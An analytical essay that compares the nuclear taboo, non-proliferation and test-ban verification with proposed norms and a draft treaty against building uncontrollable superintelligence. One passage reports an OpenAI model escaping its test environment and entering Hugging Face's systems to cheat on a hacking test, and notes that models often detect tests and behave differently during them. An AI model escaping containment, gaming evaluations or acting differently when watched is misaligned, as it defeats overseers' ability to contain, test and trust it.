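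A government can also try to make its rival's best weapon illegitimate, which Tannenwald calls normative power politics. The Soviet Union had the larger conventional army, so a ban on using nuclear weapons would have weakened it less than NATO, and Soviet diplomats regularly proposed one. American officials dismissed this as propaganda but still felt obliged to attend disarmament talks, which kept disarmament under discussion. In AI, whichever country is behind has a similar interest in denouncing the leader's project. Its denunciations would have to match what many people in the leading country already believed, as the Soviet ones did, or officials there could easily ignore them. The country that is behind would also have to give up more than the Soviet Union did, because it could not condemn building superintelligence and try to build it without breaking its own rule, whereas the Soviet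 Union condemned only the use of nuclear weapons and could keep making them.

The consciences of individual leaders made a difference too. Robert McNamara and Dean Rusk, the secretaries of defense and state under Kennedy and Johnson, found the idea of using nuclear weapons largely unthinkable. They indicated that they would never advise a president to use them first, blocked the development of small nuclear weapons and introduced electronic locks to prevent an unauthorised launch. For conscience to restrain AI, the people who can approve a dangerous training run must object to it themselves, and they need some equivalent of the locks to bind successors who don't object. That is a lot to ask of executives whose companies exist to build advanced AI, whereas McNamara and Rusk did not owe their careers to nuclear weapons. Who holds office is also partly a matter of luck. Tannenwald thinks that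 if Eisenhower had been president before Truman, the taboo might have developed quite differently or not at all.

The remaining way to build stigma is through repeated restraint. States refrained from using nuclear weapons in the early crises for many reasons, including a shortage of bombs, fear of retaliation and chance. Each crisis that passed without nuclear use made it harder to justify in the next one, until restraint felt like an obligation. An AI norm would need a similar series of occasions on which someone could have built uncontrollable AI and visibly did not, since a refusal that a company keeps secret sets no precedent. The record might begin with smaller acts, such as a company publicly abandoning a training run because nobody could show that the resulting system would be controllable.

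### Taboo, tradition or fear of retaliation

This history would matter much less if states had refrained from using nuclear weapons only because they feared nuclear retaliation. Goddard and Larkin (2025), in *Nuclear Shibboleths*, distinguish two parts of that explanation. A state may hold back because retaliation would do unacceptable damage, or because it believes the enemy would actually retaliate.

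Deterrence explains well why the superpowers did not attack each other after the late 1950s, when Soviet weapons began to threaten the United States itself. But Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, lists many cases that deterrence does not explain. The United States had a nuclear monopoly or an overwhelming lead for about ten years, yet it used no nuclear weapons in Korea. Later it used none in Vietnam or against Iraq in 1991, Britain used none against Argentina in 1982, and the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using them. None of those enemies could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Several non-nuclear states also attacked the forces of nuclear ones, which suggests that they did not expect a nuclear response.

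Supporters of deterrence can answer some of this. A nuclear state might fear retaliation by its victim's ally, which is plausible for Korea and Vietnam, where the enemy had Soviet backing, but much less so for Argentina. It might also fear setting a precedent that a future enemy would follow, though that is self-restraint rather than deterrence by a present enemy.

Self-restraint of this kind is central to the rival account by the political scientist T. V. Paul. In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), Paul argues that leaders recognised how horrendous the weapons' effects were, especially after the hydrogen bomb tests. They concluded that using them on a weaker enemy would ruin their reputation, signal bad intentions and set a bad precedent. Later leaders held back partly because earlier ones had, and the habit became a tradition. In this account, moral arguments matter mainly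 because they make using the weapons more damaging to reputation. Paul also thinks the nuclear powers partly invented the tradition, because it made their monopoly look more legitimate.

Paul objects to the word "taboo". He writes in *Taboo or tradition?* (2010) that a true taboo forbids people even to discuss breaking it, whereas nuclear states have plans for using their weapons and have considered doing so in many crises. He expects a tradition to give way under enough pressure. Tannenwald grants that the prohibition is more fragile than the one on incest, but points out that leaders themselves spoke of a taboo and felt bound by it.

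Restraint towards weak enemies suggests that deterrence is not the whole explanation, but Paul and Tannenwald both expect such restraint, so it does not decide between them. Leaders' private statements are more useful, and they offer some support for both accounts. Truman was horrified by what the bomb did to civilians, and Rusk thought that Americans would have worn "the mark of Cain" for generations if they had used it again. Eisenhower and Dulles did not share the taboo, and neither did Nixon and Kissinger, who felt constrained in Vietnam by what other people believed. Paul's account therefore describes these four men rather well. But the reputation they were protecting was at risk only because millions of other people thought that nuclear use was wrong, and Tannenwald's history explains how those people came to think so.

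Some of the aversion to nuclear explosives is hard to explain as calculation. A proposal in the 1970s would have generated clean electricity by exploding tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. Schelling saw American arms controllers and energy analysts dismiss it unanimously and without argument, as though the objections were too obvious to state. But a survey experiment in *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) found that the American public has only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons.

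The recent war with Iran is another case. The nuclear-armed United States and Israel attacked a country that had no bomb, and Iran fought back without visibly taking the risk of a nuclear reply into account, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Turns out having nukes provided the US very little leverage*. In March 2026 White House adviser David Sacks warned that Israel might contemplate using nuclear weapons, and President Trump said that it never would, according to Annahar's *The return of nuclear threats in the Middle East*. On 7 April Trump himself threatened to end civilisation in Iran. Many experts took this as a nuclear threat, according to Squassoni's *Nuclear costs of the Iran War* (2026), but he did not carry it out. The restraint proves little, because conventional bombing had already killed Iran's supreme leader and much of its military command. The open talk of nuclear use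 fits Paul's "tradition" better than it fits a taboo.

The difference between Paul and Tannenwald matters in practice for AI. If a concern for reputation is enough, campaigners need only convince the investors, voters and allied governments whose good opinion AI companies want, which is easier than converting the heads of those companies. But reputation can restrain only what other people find out about. A state cannot use a nuclear weapon in war without everyone knowing, whereas a company might train a dangerous system in secret and keep its reputation until it was too late. Only builders who themselves thought it wrong would stop when no one else could see what they were doing. A norm against building uncontrollable AI may therefore need more sincere believers than the nuclear taboo did, and some of them would have to be builders.

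### What transfers to AI

The most encouraging lesson for AI campaigners is that a stigma can begin without the consent of the great powers. But although the United States argued against the nuclear taboo, it did not break it. If Truman had used the bomb in Korea, or Eisenhower in the Taiwan Strait, anti-nuclear campaigners would have had no record of restraint to defend. Schelling asks whether the tradition could have recovered from such a breach and answers that nobody knows. AI campaigners can likewise manage for a while without the approval of the leading countries and companies, but only if those countries and companies refrain from building uncontrollable AI.

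They would probably also need time. Nineteen years passed between Hiroshima and Johnson's speech, and Tannenwald thinks the slow spread of nuclear weapons to other countries helped the taboo become established. The essay on a moral backlash, written for a competition about whether human-level AI would arrive by 2043, allowed twenty years for the backlash to arise. The companies now trying to build superintelligence hope to succeed much sooner than that.

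The nuclear campaigners could also point to two destroyed cities. It is unclear whether a norm can form without a disaster, but an AI disaster might leave nobody to learn from it. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, writes that humanity has been lucky with nuclear weapons but would not get a second chance to avoid extinction if it lost control of AI (Browne, 2026). He argues that all governments should in principle be able to agree to prohibit superintelligence.

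The antinuclear movement wanted to abolish nuclear weapons but achieved only a taboo on using them. Tannenwald concludes that banning the use of these weapons is easier than banning the weapons themselves, and that decades of UN disarmament talks did far more to stigmatise them than to reduce their number. The movement's failure may be more relevant to AI than its success, because a norm against building uncontrollable AI would have to prohibit the systems themselves, not only their use.

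The anti-nuclear movement came closest to stopping development with the halt to testing. But governments wrote the ban on atmospheric tests into a treaty, and the unwritten restraint on other tests is under strain. E-International Relations' *From Hiroshima to Ukraine* notes that in October 2025 Trump announced the United States would resume nuclear testing after more than thirty years.

AI builders could also revive a version of Dulles's argument that technology had changed the character of nuclear weapons and that the small new ones were acceptable. The taboo survived because most people would not accept smallness as an excuse, but the argument has never fully disappeared. Tannenwald's *The Great Unraveling* describes American plans for more precise warheads that would kill fewer civilians, which makes them easier to defend morally and therefore more tempting to use. Goddard and Larkin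 expect the future of non-use to depend on who wins such disputes over what the norm permits, which scholars call norm contestation.

A norm against uncontrollable AI invites this dispute from the start, because a builder can always reply that its own system is controllable. The Future of Life Institute's statement partly addresses this by requiring broad scientific agreement, so that the builder's word is not enough. Refusing to consider any exceptions would be closer to the nuclear model but harder to justify, since a superintelligence that people really could control might do a great deal of good.

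Building advanced AI is also prestigious. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) contrasts it with chemical and biological weapons, which carry a powerful stigma, and with nuclear weapons, which bring both stigma and prestige. A country gains standing by leading in AI and looks weak if it holds back. Nuclear states could have the prestige and avoid most of the stigma, because the prestige came from owning the bomb and the stigma from using it. Campaigners against superintelligence would have to attach stigma to building it, even though building advanced AI now brings prestige.

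## The view that competition will prevent such a norm

Sceptics expect companies and governments to keep building for prestige and profit, despite what campaigners say. They argue that anyone who holds back gives the advantage to someone who does not, so a norm never forms. Their reasons differ and sometimes conflict. Some think a responsible country must win the race to superintelligence, while others doubt that the word means anything.

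### The bomb spread less than forecasters expected

The nuclear taboo forbids using nuclear weapons, and it did not stop anyone from building them. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and at the end of the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 aimed at each other. Tannenwald could therefore be right about non-use, and the taboo could still offer no precedent for the norm that AI campaigners want, which is against building.

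A better precedent is that only nine states have the bomb. In the magazine Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, who runs a grant programme on nuclear risk, recalls failed forecasts that it would spread further. In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that no country able to make atomic weapons had yet "resisted the temptation". In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have the bomb by the 1970s. A secret study behind his warning named eight that might get it by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel had it by then. India tested a device the next year, South Africa later built six warheads and dismantled them, and the other four never built any. After India's test the CIA listed ten more countries with the means and motive to follow, but only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have built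 the bomb since.

Many countries without nuclear weapons could have built them. From the 1950s a dozen countries seriously considered or pursued nuclear weapons, and about two dozen still keep some of the necessary technology as a hedge. Robichaud argues that most governments weighed the costs and benefits and decided against the bomb, and that the great powers deliberately changed those costs and benefits. The United States promised to defend allies that didn't build the bomb, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions among its own allies. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without the bomb promised not to acquire it and got help with civilian nuclear power. The early treaty was more of a signal than a barrier, since France, China and several countries with active weapons programmes stayed out. After 1974 exporters tightened their rules on nuclear equipment and more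 states joined the treaty, which made building a bomb slower, more expensive and more likely to bring sanctions. Israel also bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

Ideas of prestige changed too. Charles de Gaulle wanted the bomb partly to show that France was still a great power, whereas a government that seeks one today risks becoming an outcast. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, describes a stigma against even considering a move outside the treaty. He calls this the "nuclear taboo", but it differs from Tannenwald's norm because it concerns having the bomb and is written in a treaty. Robichaud thinks the norm against having the bomb may have mattered more than the guarantees, export controls or sanctions.

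A norm against building a technology can therefore work, but the nuclear norm mostly restrained countries that were behind. The five exempt powers kept enlarging their arsenals, and a ban on uncontrollable AI could not allow such exemptions. The United States and China also have no stronger ally to protect them, as Germany and Japan did. Ukraine's experience is also discouraging. In the 1990s it gave up the Soviet weapons on its soil in return for economic help and promises about its security, and Russia, which had made some of those promises, later invaded.

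Some analysts conclude that governments should restrict conduct rather than the technology itself. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) cite a 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property by hacking, although neither country could have stopped the other from learning how. They also cite the Outer Space Treaty, which lets states develop powerful space technology but bans them from stationing nuclear weapons in orbit. Rules on conduct like these would not cover an AI system that escapes before anyone uses it, but one of their suggestions does apply to development. A 1972 agreement required the American and Soviet navies to warn each other of dangerous manoeuvres, and Klyman and Piliero suggest that states announce large training runs in the same way. Governments might accept this sooner than a ban, because they could still carry out the runs they announced.

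### What restraint would cost

AI builders profit from each improvement that takes them closer to the forbidden limit, whereas a country that did without nuclear weapons lost little that its economy needed. Ali Dasdan develops this argument in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, which compares AI with weapons that governments have partly brought under control and rates AI as the hardest case on all eight of its dimensions.

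| Dimension | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited, military only | High, military only | Extreme, military and economic |
| Separating civilian from military work | Partly possible | Possible, at enrichment | Impossible |
| Verification | Visible facilities | Detectable materials | Unobservable software |
| Cost to reputation | High | High | Low, since leading brings prestige |
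| Barriers to entry | Moderate | Very high | Low |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | Conventional weapons | None |
| Time available | Decades | Decades | Years |
| Economic and military motives coincide | No | No | Yes |

Three of these rows (strategic value, separability and the coincidence of motives) largely reflect the same important fact, that one body of AI research serves both businesses and armies. A country can run nuclear power stations without making bomb-grade fuel, but as Klyman and Piliero observe, a system that helps chemists find drugs could also help a terrorist make nerve agents. The low value Dasdan gives to biological weapons is more doubtful. The Soviet Union wanted them enough to violate the treaty against them, as the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage notes in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Brundage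 still thinks norms slowed the weapons' spread to smaller states and non-state groups.

The rating on substitutes is also questionable. In the same Perry World House collection, the political scientist James Fearon points out that North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. No conventional army could do that for a country that small. The table also rates nuclear weapons as highly damaging to reputation, which leaves out the prestige that Dasdan attributes to them in the text.

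Dasdan calls chemical and biological facilities observable but elsewhere blames failed verification for the weakness of the Biological Weapons Convention. He calls AI unobservable, although its largest data centres are hard to hide. He rates the barriers to entry as low but puts the cost of a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, which excludes most countries and companies. Copying a model becomes much cheaper once someone has shown how to build one, though, and McNamara expects this to put any stigma under serious pressure.

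The row on time supports the sceptics more than Dasdan realises. For chemical weapons, he counts from 1925, when the Geneva Protocol prohibited using poison gas in war, to 1993, when governments signed a convention against making or keeping it. So even with a rule against use in place, a rule against building took another 68 years. For AI, Dasdan cites surveys in which experts gave an even chance of human-level systems within about two decades.

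The ratings in every row also cover AI as a whole, not just uncontrollable AI. A country could give up uncontrollable AI and keep most of AI's profits and prestige, and few customers want a product that does not obey them. Sceptics can answer that nobody knows exactly where control ends, that each new step looks about as safe and profitable as the last, and that competition rewards whoever stops last. This is their most persuasive argument, and a norm would need a recognisable limit to overcome it.

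Dasdan also argues that accelerating is each competitor's best choice whatever the others do. Yet he says the winner of a race would probably deploy an unsafe system, so winning has a negative expected value even for the victor. These claims conflict, because if winning is that bad, racing is not always the best choice and the contest is an assurance game. Dasdan concedes that leaders may ignore catastrophic risk. Those who do may well race, but campaigners can try to change their minds.

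His real-world evidence is the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones to thousands a month within two years, despite years of international talks on governing weapons. This shows that such talks do little to restrain countries already fighting for survival. The war is weaker evidence about uncontrollable AI, because a drone does not normally threaten the country that launches it.

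### Staying ahead in order to slow down

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, accepts that superintelligence could be catastrophic and concludes that the United States and its allies must build it first. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his *Situational Awareness* series (June 2024), he compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence with the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thinks superintelligence could let its owner destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could be used.

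Aschenbrenner considers a safety treaty fanciful, because any government that understood the danger well enough to sign would also understand how much it could gain by breaking out. He argues that a country with a two-year lead could pause for six months at a critical moment to make its systems safer, but one with a two-month lead would not dare. The leader could then enforce safety norms on everyone else. He calls this the only path "shown to work" and says the United States took it with nuclear weapons, when it offered help with civilian technology in exchange for non-proliferation.

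Rendall and colleagues reply that it is unclear how the plan would succeed. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking China into a preventive war, then intimidate Beijing into accepting its rules or disarm it with acceptable losses. It would also have to want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration's pursuit of "global AI dominance". Aschenbrenner's fear that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent applies to an American monopoly too.

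The nuclear precedent does not support him very well either. In 1949 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb by mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one within months. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes work by the philosopher Toby Ord on how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project. Ord concludes that even with similar security, important AI ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind, leaving very little time for safety research. Hatz also reports a study of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other. By then the United States had lost its monopoly, so it did not impose the treaty from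 a position of safety.

A sprint to beat China might also prompt it to start racing. Aschenbrenner writes of what China will do "if and when" it wakes up to the technology. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing yet, and they do not see the level of secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. They attribute much of the talk of a race to American technology companies, which benefit from it, and warn that China may start racing if that talk prevails.

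Fearon disputes that the winner would dominate, because a state that can still destroy a few of an invader's cities is dangerous to invade, however good the invader's drones are. If AI produced a perfect missile defence, a weaker nuclear state could try to smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. The weaker state's generals could also choose between plans of attack by tossing a coin in private, which no AI could predict. Fearon therefore sees no military advantage large enough to justify a panicked race. If he is right, nuclear powers would lose less by holding back than Aschenbrenner thinks, and a norm would be easier to keep. Rendall and colleagues caution that fear of a disarming strike could make governments quick to attack even if the fear were unjustified.

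If somebody is certain to build superintelligence, it matters whether the builder is careful. But the purpose of a norm would be to remove that certainty, so it cannot be the reason for giving up on a norm.

### Doubts about the danger

A prohibition also needs people to agree that there is something to prohibit. Fearon calls the idea of AI that vastly exceeds human capabilities "more of a placeholder than a definition". He argues that if people may credit such AI with any power that physics allows, they can imagine endless threats and no defence, and the only rational policy would be to destroy all such research everywhere. He would rather ask what superintelligence could not do. Rendall and colleagues suspect him of using this to dismiss the threat, and reply that dangers hard to conceive of, as viruses were before modern medicine, are not necessarily improbable. Their suspicion is a little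 unfair, because Fearon says he has no "considered views" on AI that threatens people through its own agency.

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches about AI's social and economic effects at Stanford, rejects the danger outright in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (Persuasion, July 2026). He argues that intelligence is a loose collection of skills, not a quantity on which machines can overtake people. He also argues that self-improvement runs into limits, just as a faster browser can never load a page before the user asks for it, and that computers have only the goals people give them. He thinks a ban would have to stop all related research, including work that might produce vaccines or prevent car accidents, because no test separates superintelligence from other advanced AI.

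Some of this is reasonable, especially his worry that a vague ban would cover too much. But a limit to self-improvement could lie below human ability or far above it, and a system can get out of control without having goals of its own. Kaplan discusses an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment that month and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a hacking test. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards and told the model to attempt advanced attacks. Kaplan finds it reassuring that the model then finished its task and reported the results. But the model still escaped an environment meant to contain it, and it did so while pursuing a goal OpenAI had given it. Rendall and colleagues cite the same incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to obtain rewards.

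Further evidence could change either side's view. Kaplan would have to reconsider if systems in ordinary use, with their safeguards on, resisted shutdown or kept pursuing some aim after their work was done. Faster and faster gains from AI that designs its successors would count against his claim that improvement levels off. People who fear loss of control should worry less if those gains stalled, or if methods of correcting and stopping AI kept working as systems became more capable. Passing a safety test is weaker evidence than it used to be, because leading models can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently during them.

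People who doubt that AI could escape control can still support norms on how it is used. Kaplan wants government standards for powerful systems and a clear international statement against using AI to design deadly viruses, which would be a norm of this kind. A norm against building would require doubters to give up something valuable because of a danger they consider imaginary. It could hold even if many members of the public were doubters, but probably not if the few people able to build the system were.

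### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Hatz reviewed 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The same differences come up repeatedly in them: AI is software, it develops very quickly, private companies lead the work, and nothing like Hiroshima has produced agreement about its risks. Klyman and Piliero think these differences outweigh the similarities. They note that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023, while governments built two.

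Hatz is more favourable to the comparison, though not as a source of policies to copy. She finds that it gives researchers a vocabulary for strategic rivalry and cautionary examples of failed plans. It also makes radical proposals easier to discuss, since governments in the 1940s seriously considered handing atomic energy to an international body. A mismatch between the two cases can also be informative if it shows why a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI.

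Several of the scholars she reviews also warn against drawing firm conclusions from a single history that nobody can rerun, a warning that applies to sceptics as well as campaigners.

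## The view that only a written treaty with inspection would hold

Supporters of a treaty agree with the sceptics that rivals will not hold back on trust alone, so they conclude that governments must write limits down, inspect one another and punish cheats. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a web page by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI that accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that any leader who understood superintelligence would fear for his own life and want to join a ban. Yudkowsky and Soares want enforcement because some leaders will not understand. A leader who thinks AI has a 95% chance of bringing great wealth and power, and a 5% chance of killing everyone, might take the gamble. He would be less likely to take it if the major powers had warned that they would treat the attempt as a threat to their own survival. Yudkowsky and Soares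 accept that those powers might have to use force.

People who hold this view think an unwritten norm would be too vague. An engineer cannot tell from a shared belief that nobody should build uncontrollable AI whether next month's training run is acceptable. They also think a norm would form too slowly. The nuclear taboo took about two decades to become established, and Scher and colleagues warn that each year of delay puts more AI chips into the world and gives governments more time to build secret facilities. People who hold this view worry most about cheating, because without inspection, rivals may lack the confidence in each other that an assurance game requires.

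### What the draft agreement would require

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted at MIRI in November 2025 backs its ban on superintelligence with limits on training computation that inspectors can measure. Training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations would be banned. For runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, the developer would have to hand over its code and data in advance, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs below 10<sup>22</sup> would need no permission. Many models trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations already exist, and anyone can download some of them, so a separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> would apply to further training of existing models. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

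Limits on chips would make the limits on training enforceable. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. A cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. This is feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print them.

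These limits would achieve little if researchers kept finding ways to do more with less computing. The draft therefore also restricts research on better general training methods, training across many scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to follow many of them. Scher and colleagues also concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea".

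A state that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection, and the suspected state would have to open the site within 24 hours. But an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. (Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it.) The draft partly compensates with permanent monitoring of declared sites, asylum for whistleblowers, and freedom for each power to use its own intelligence services, but none of these would give inspectors access to an undeclared military site.

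If a state kept building, the others would normally start with sanctions. They could then sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The parties would promise not to retaliate against such action if it was measured. This is much like the threat of sabotage in MAIM, except that the treaty would define the line and inspectors would report who had crossed it. A state could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters. It is hard to imagine the United States or China doing that after deciding to leave. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, noting that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

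### Inspection that a rival refused: the Baruch Plan

Governments considered an equally ambitious plan for atomic energy in 1946. That March an American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal concluded that inspectors alone could not police national atomic programmes, because much of the work needed for a power station is also needed for a bomb. It recommended an international authority that would control the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself. The draft AI agreement is milder in that it would leave data centres in private hands.

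Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations in June, added that violators must face swift punishment that no great power could veto. The United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months. The veto would stay, and there would be no international inspectors. The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American approach that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not succeed without Soviet consent, and it went no further.

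Each side had reasons to refuse the other's proposal. Inspectors would have exposed the Soviet bomb programme, which was already under way, and much else that Stalin kept secret. Gromyko's version would have disarmed the United States without giving it a way to check whether the Soviet programme had stopped. The case shows that a state can reject an agreement because of the inspection that would make it trustworthy. It does not show that a treaty without inspectors would have been enough, since a ban on Gromyko's terms would probably have failed too.

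The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues in effect restores the veto that Baruch wanted to abolish. The United States and China could each block an official finding against itself, which makes the draft easier for them to sign. But either could still attack the other's data centres on its own judgement, and the council would review the attack afterwards. A government that won't accept foreign inspectors may find this just as hard to accept.

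Great powers have accepted inspectors since then. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could watch the gates of designated former missile factories for up to thirteen years and weigh the trucks that came out, but they could not go inside. The 1991 START treaty led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. Reaching these agreements took more than forty years from the Baruch Plan and a reforming Soviet leader. The missile factories also had little civilian business to protect, whereas a data centre may hold the secrets of thousands of customers.

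### A text without inspectors: Soviet biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is close to what Gromyko had wanted for atomic weapons. It bans developing, making and keeping biological weapons but has no inspectorate. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to write the convention and was one of three governments that kept the official text. At about the same time, it was expanding its biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, outwardly a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height, working on diseases that included anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and many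 Western scientists found this plausible. The full scale of the programme began to emerge only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

Some of the scientists believed that the United States was cheating too, even though President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969. Neither side could check the other, so a sincere renunciation did not convince the people who most needed to believe it. An unwritten norm against uncontrollable AI would have the same weakness, and one party that cheated successfully could cause the disaster.

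It is less certain that inspectors would have caught the Soviet programme early. British and American experts who visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 met with evasion but still left convinced that the work was offensive. However, Pasechnik had already told their governments what to look for. This favours the whistleblower protections in the draft AI agreement, perhaps more than its challenge inspections. Soviet leaders also never tried to defend biological weapons in public, which is some evidence that the prohibition led them to hide the programme, although it did not make them stop.

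### Nuclear testing: a treaty that is not in force

Nuclear testing is a more encouraging case for people who doubt that inspectors are essential. Governments had set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions before the UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in September 1996. After that, India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested between 2006 and 2017 (Hall, 2026, *30 years later*). None of the three had signed the treaty.

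The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) has never taken effect. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Договор, не испытанный временем* ("A treaty untested by time", 2026) that a 179th country had recently ratified it. But 44 named states must all ratify the treaty before it enters into force, and nine have not, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's monitoring network already operates, with about 300 facilities that monitor for explosions and sample the air for radioactive traces. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the network works better than the negotiators expected. Short-notice inspections on the ground cannot begin until the treaty is in force.

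Testing has therefore almost stopped under a written rule that lacks full legal force, with good remote detection and no inspectors. Self-interest also helps. The United States carried out more than half of all tests, and *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025) reports experts' view that a return to testing would give other countries a chance to catch up. A ban that preserves the leader's advantage is easier for the leader to accept. The AI draft is less attractive to the United States because, according to Scher and colleagues, it would give up America's technological lead.

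President Trump's order of 30 October 2025 told the "Department of War" to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear what he meant. In *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, Lewis and Stein (2025) noted that the Department of Energy does the testing, and that it routinely tests weapons without nuclear explosions. President Putin promised "reciprocal measures" if the United States went ahead. According to *The Unravelling of the Global Nuclear Order*, from the Indian think tank IDSA, an American official in February 2026 accused China of a secret test on 22 June 2020. China had allegedly muffled the shock by setting off the bomb inside a large cavity, a technique called "decoupling". China denied it, and the Arms Control Association calls the seismic data inconclusive.

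The dispute concerns explosions so small that the monitoring network might miss them. Nobody has openly broken the moratorium since 2017 with an explosion large enough to detect reliably, but the United States has cited suspected cheating with smaller ones as a reason to test. At a meeting in August 2026, the UN's disarmament chief warned that "even contemplating" new tests was dangerous (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

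By early October 2026 Trump's order had not led to a nuclear explosion, but efforts to improve monitoring had followed it. On 30 September the American nuclear weapons agency, the NNSA, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of low-yield nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) linked the experiment to the accusation against China. A few days later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pressing for such visits. A government that distrusts treaties was asking for something close to inspection. This is good evidence that suspicion eventually creates a demand for inspection.

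### What outsiders can see of an AI project

Seismometers in other countries can detect a nuclear test but not a training run, though the largest runs need buildings that are hard to hide. One H100 chip uses about 700 watts, similar to an average American home, and a data centre with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much electricity as a small city. Satellites can detect its substations, transmission lines and waste heat. A government could disguise the data centre as another facility that uses a lot of power, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit aluminium smelters. Sales records would show where many of the chips had gone.

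Smaller clusters are harder to find, and some are still large enough to break the proposed limit quickly. The table combines the draft's estimates.

| Size of cluster, in H100s | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Difficulty of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | Hard, and harder below this size |
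| 16 | 2 years | Very hard |

The row for 1,000 chips is the most worrying, because a cluster of that size might escape notice and could complete a forbidden run in under two weeks. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and even the lower number would fill a hundred such clusters. Still, a run that barely crosses the line would produce a model comparable to some that companies released for free in 2025, so catching every forbidden run matters less than catching the large ones.

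Seeing a data centre also does not reveal what its chips are doing, because one that trains a forbidden system can look the same from the outside as one that runs a finished model for customers. Inspectors inside could hinder training by requiring slow cables between chips, since training with the methods of 2025 needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. But satellites cannot detect a new algorithm, or a finished model that a company has not released. Governments would have to learn about these from spies, interviews or employees willing to talk.

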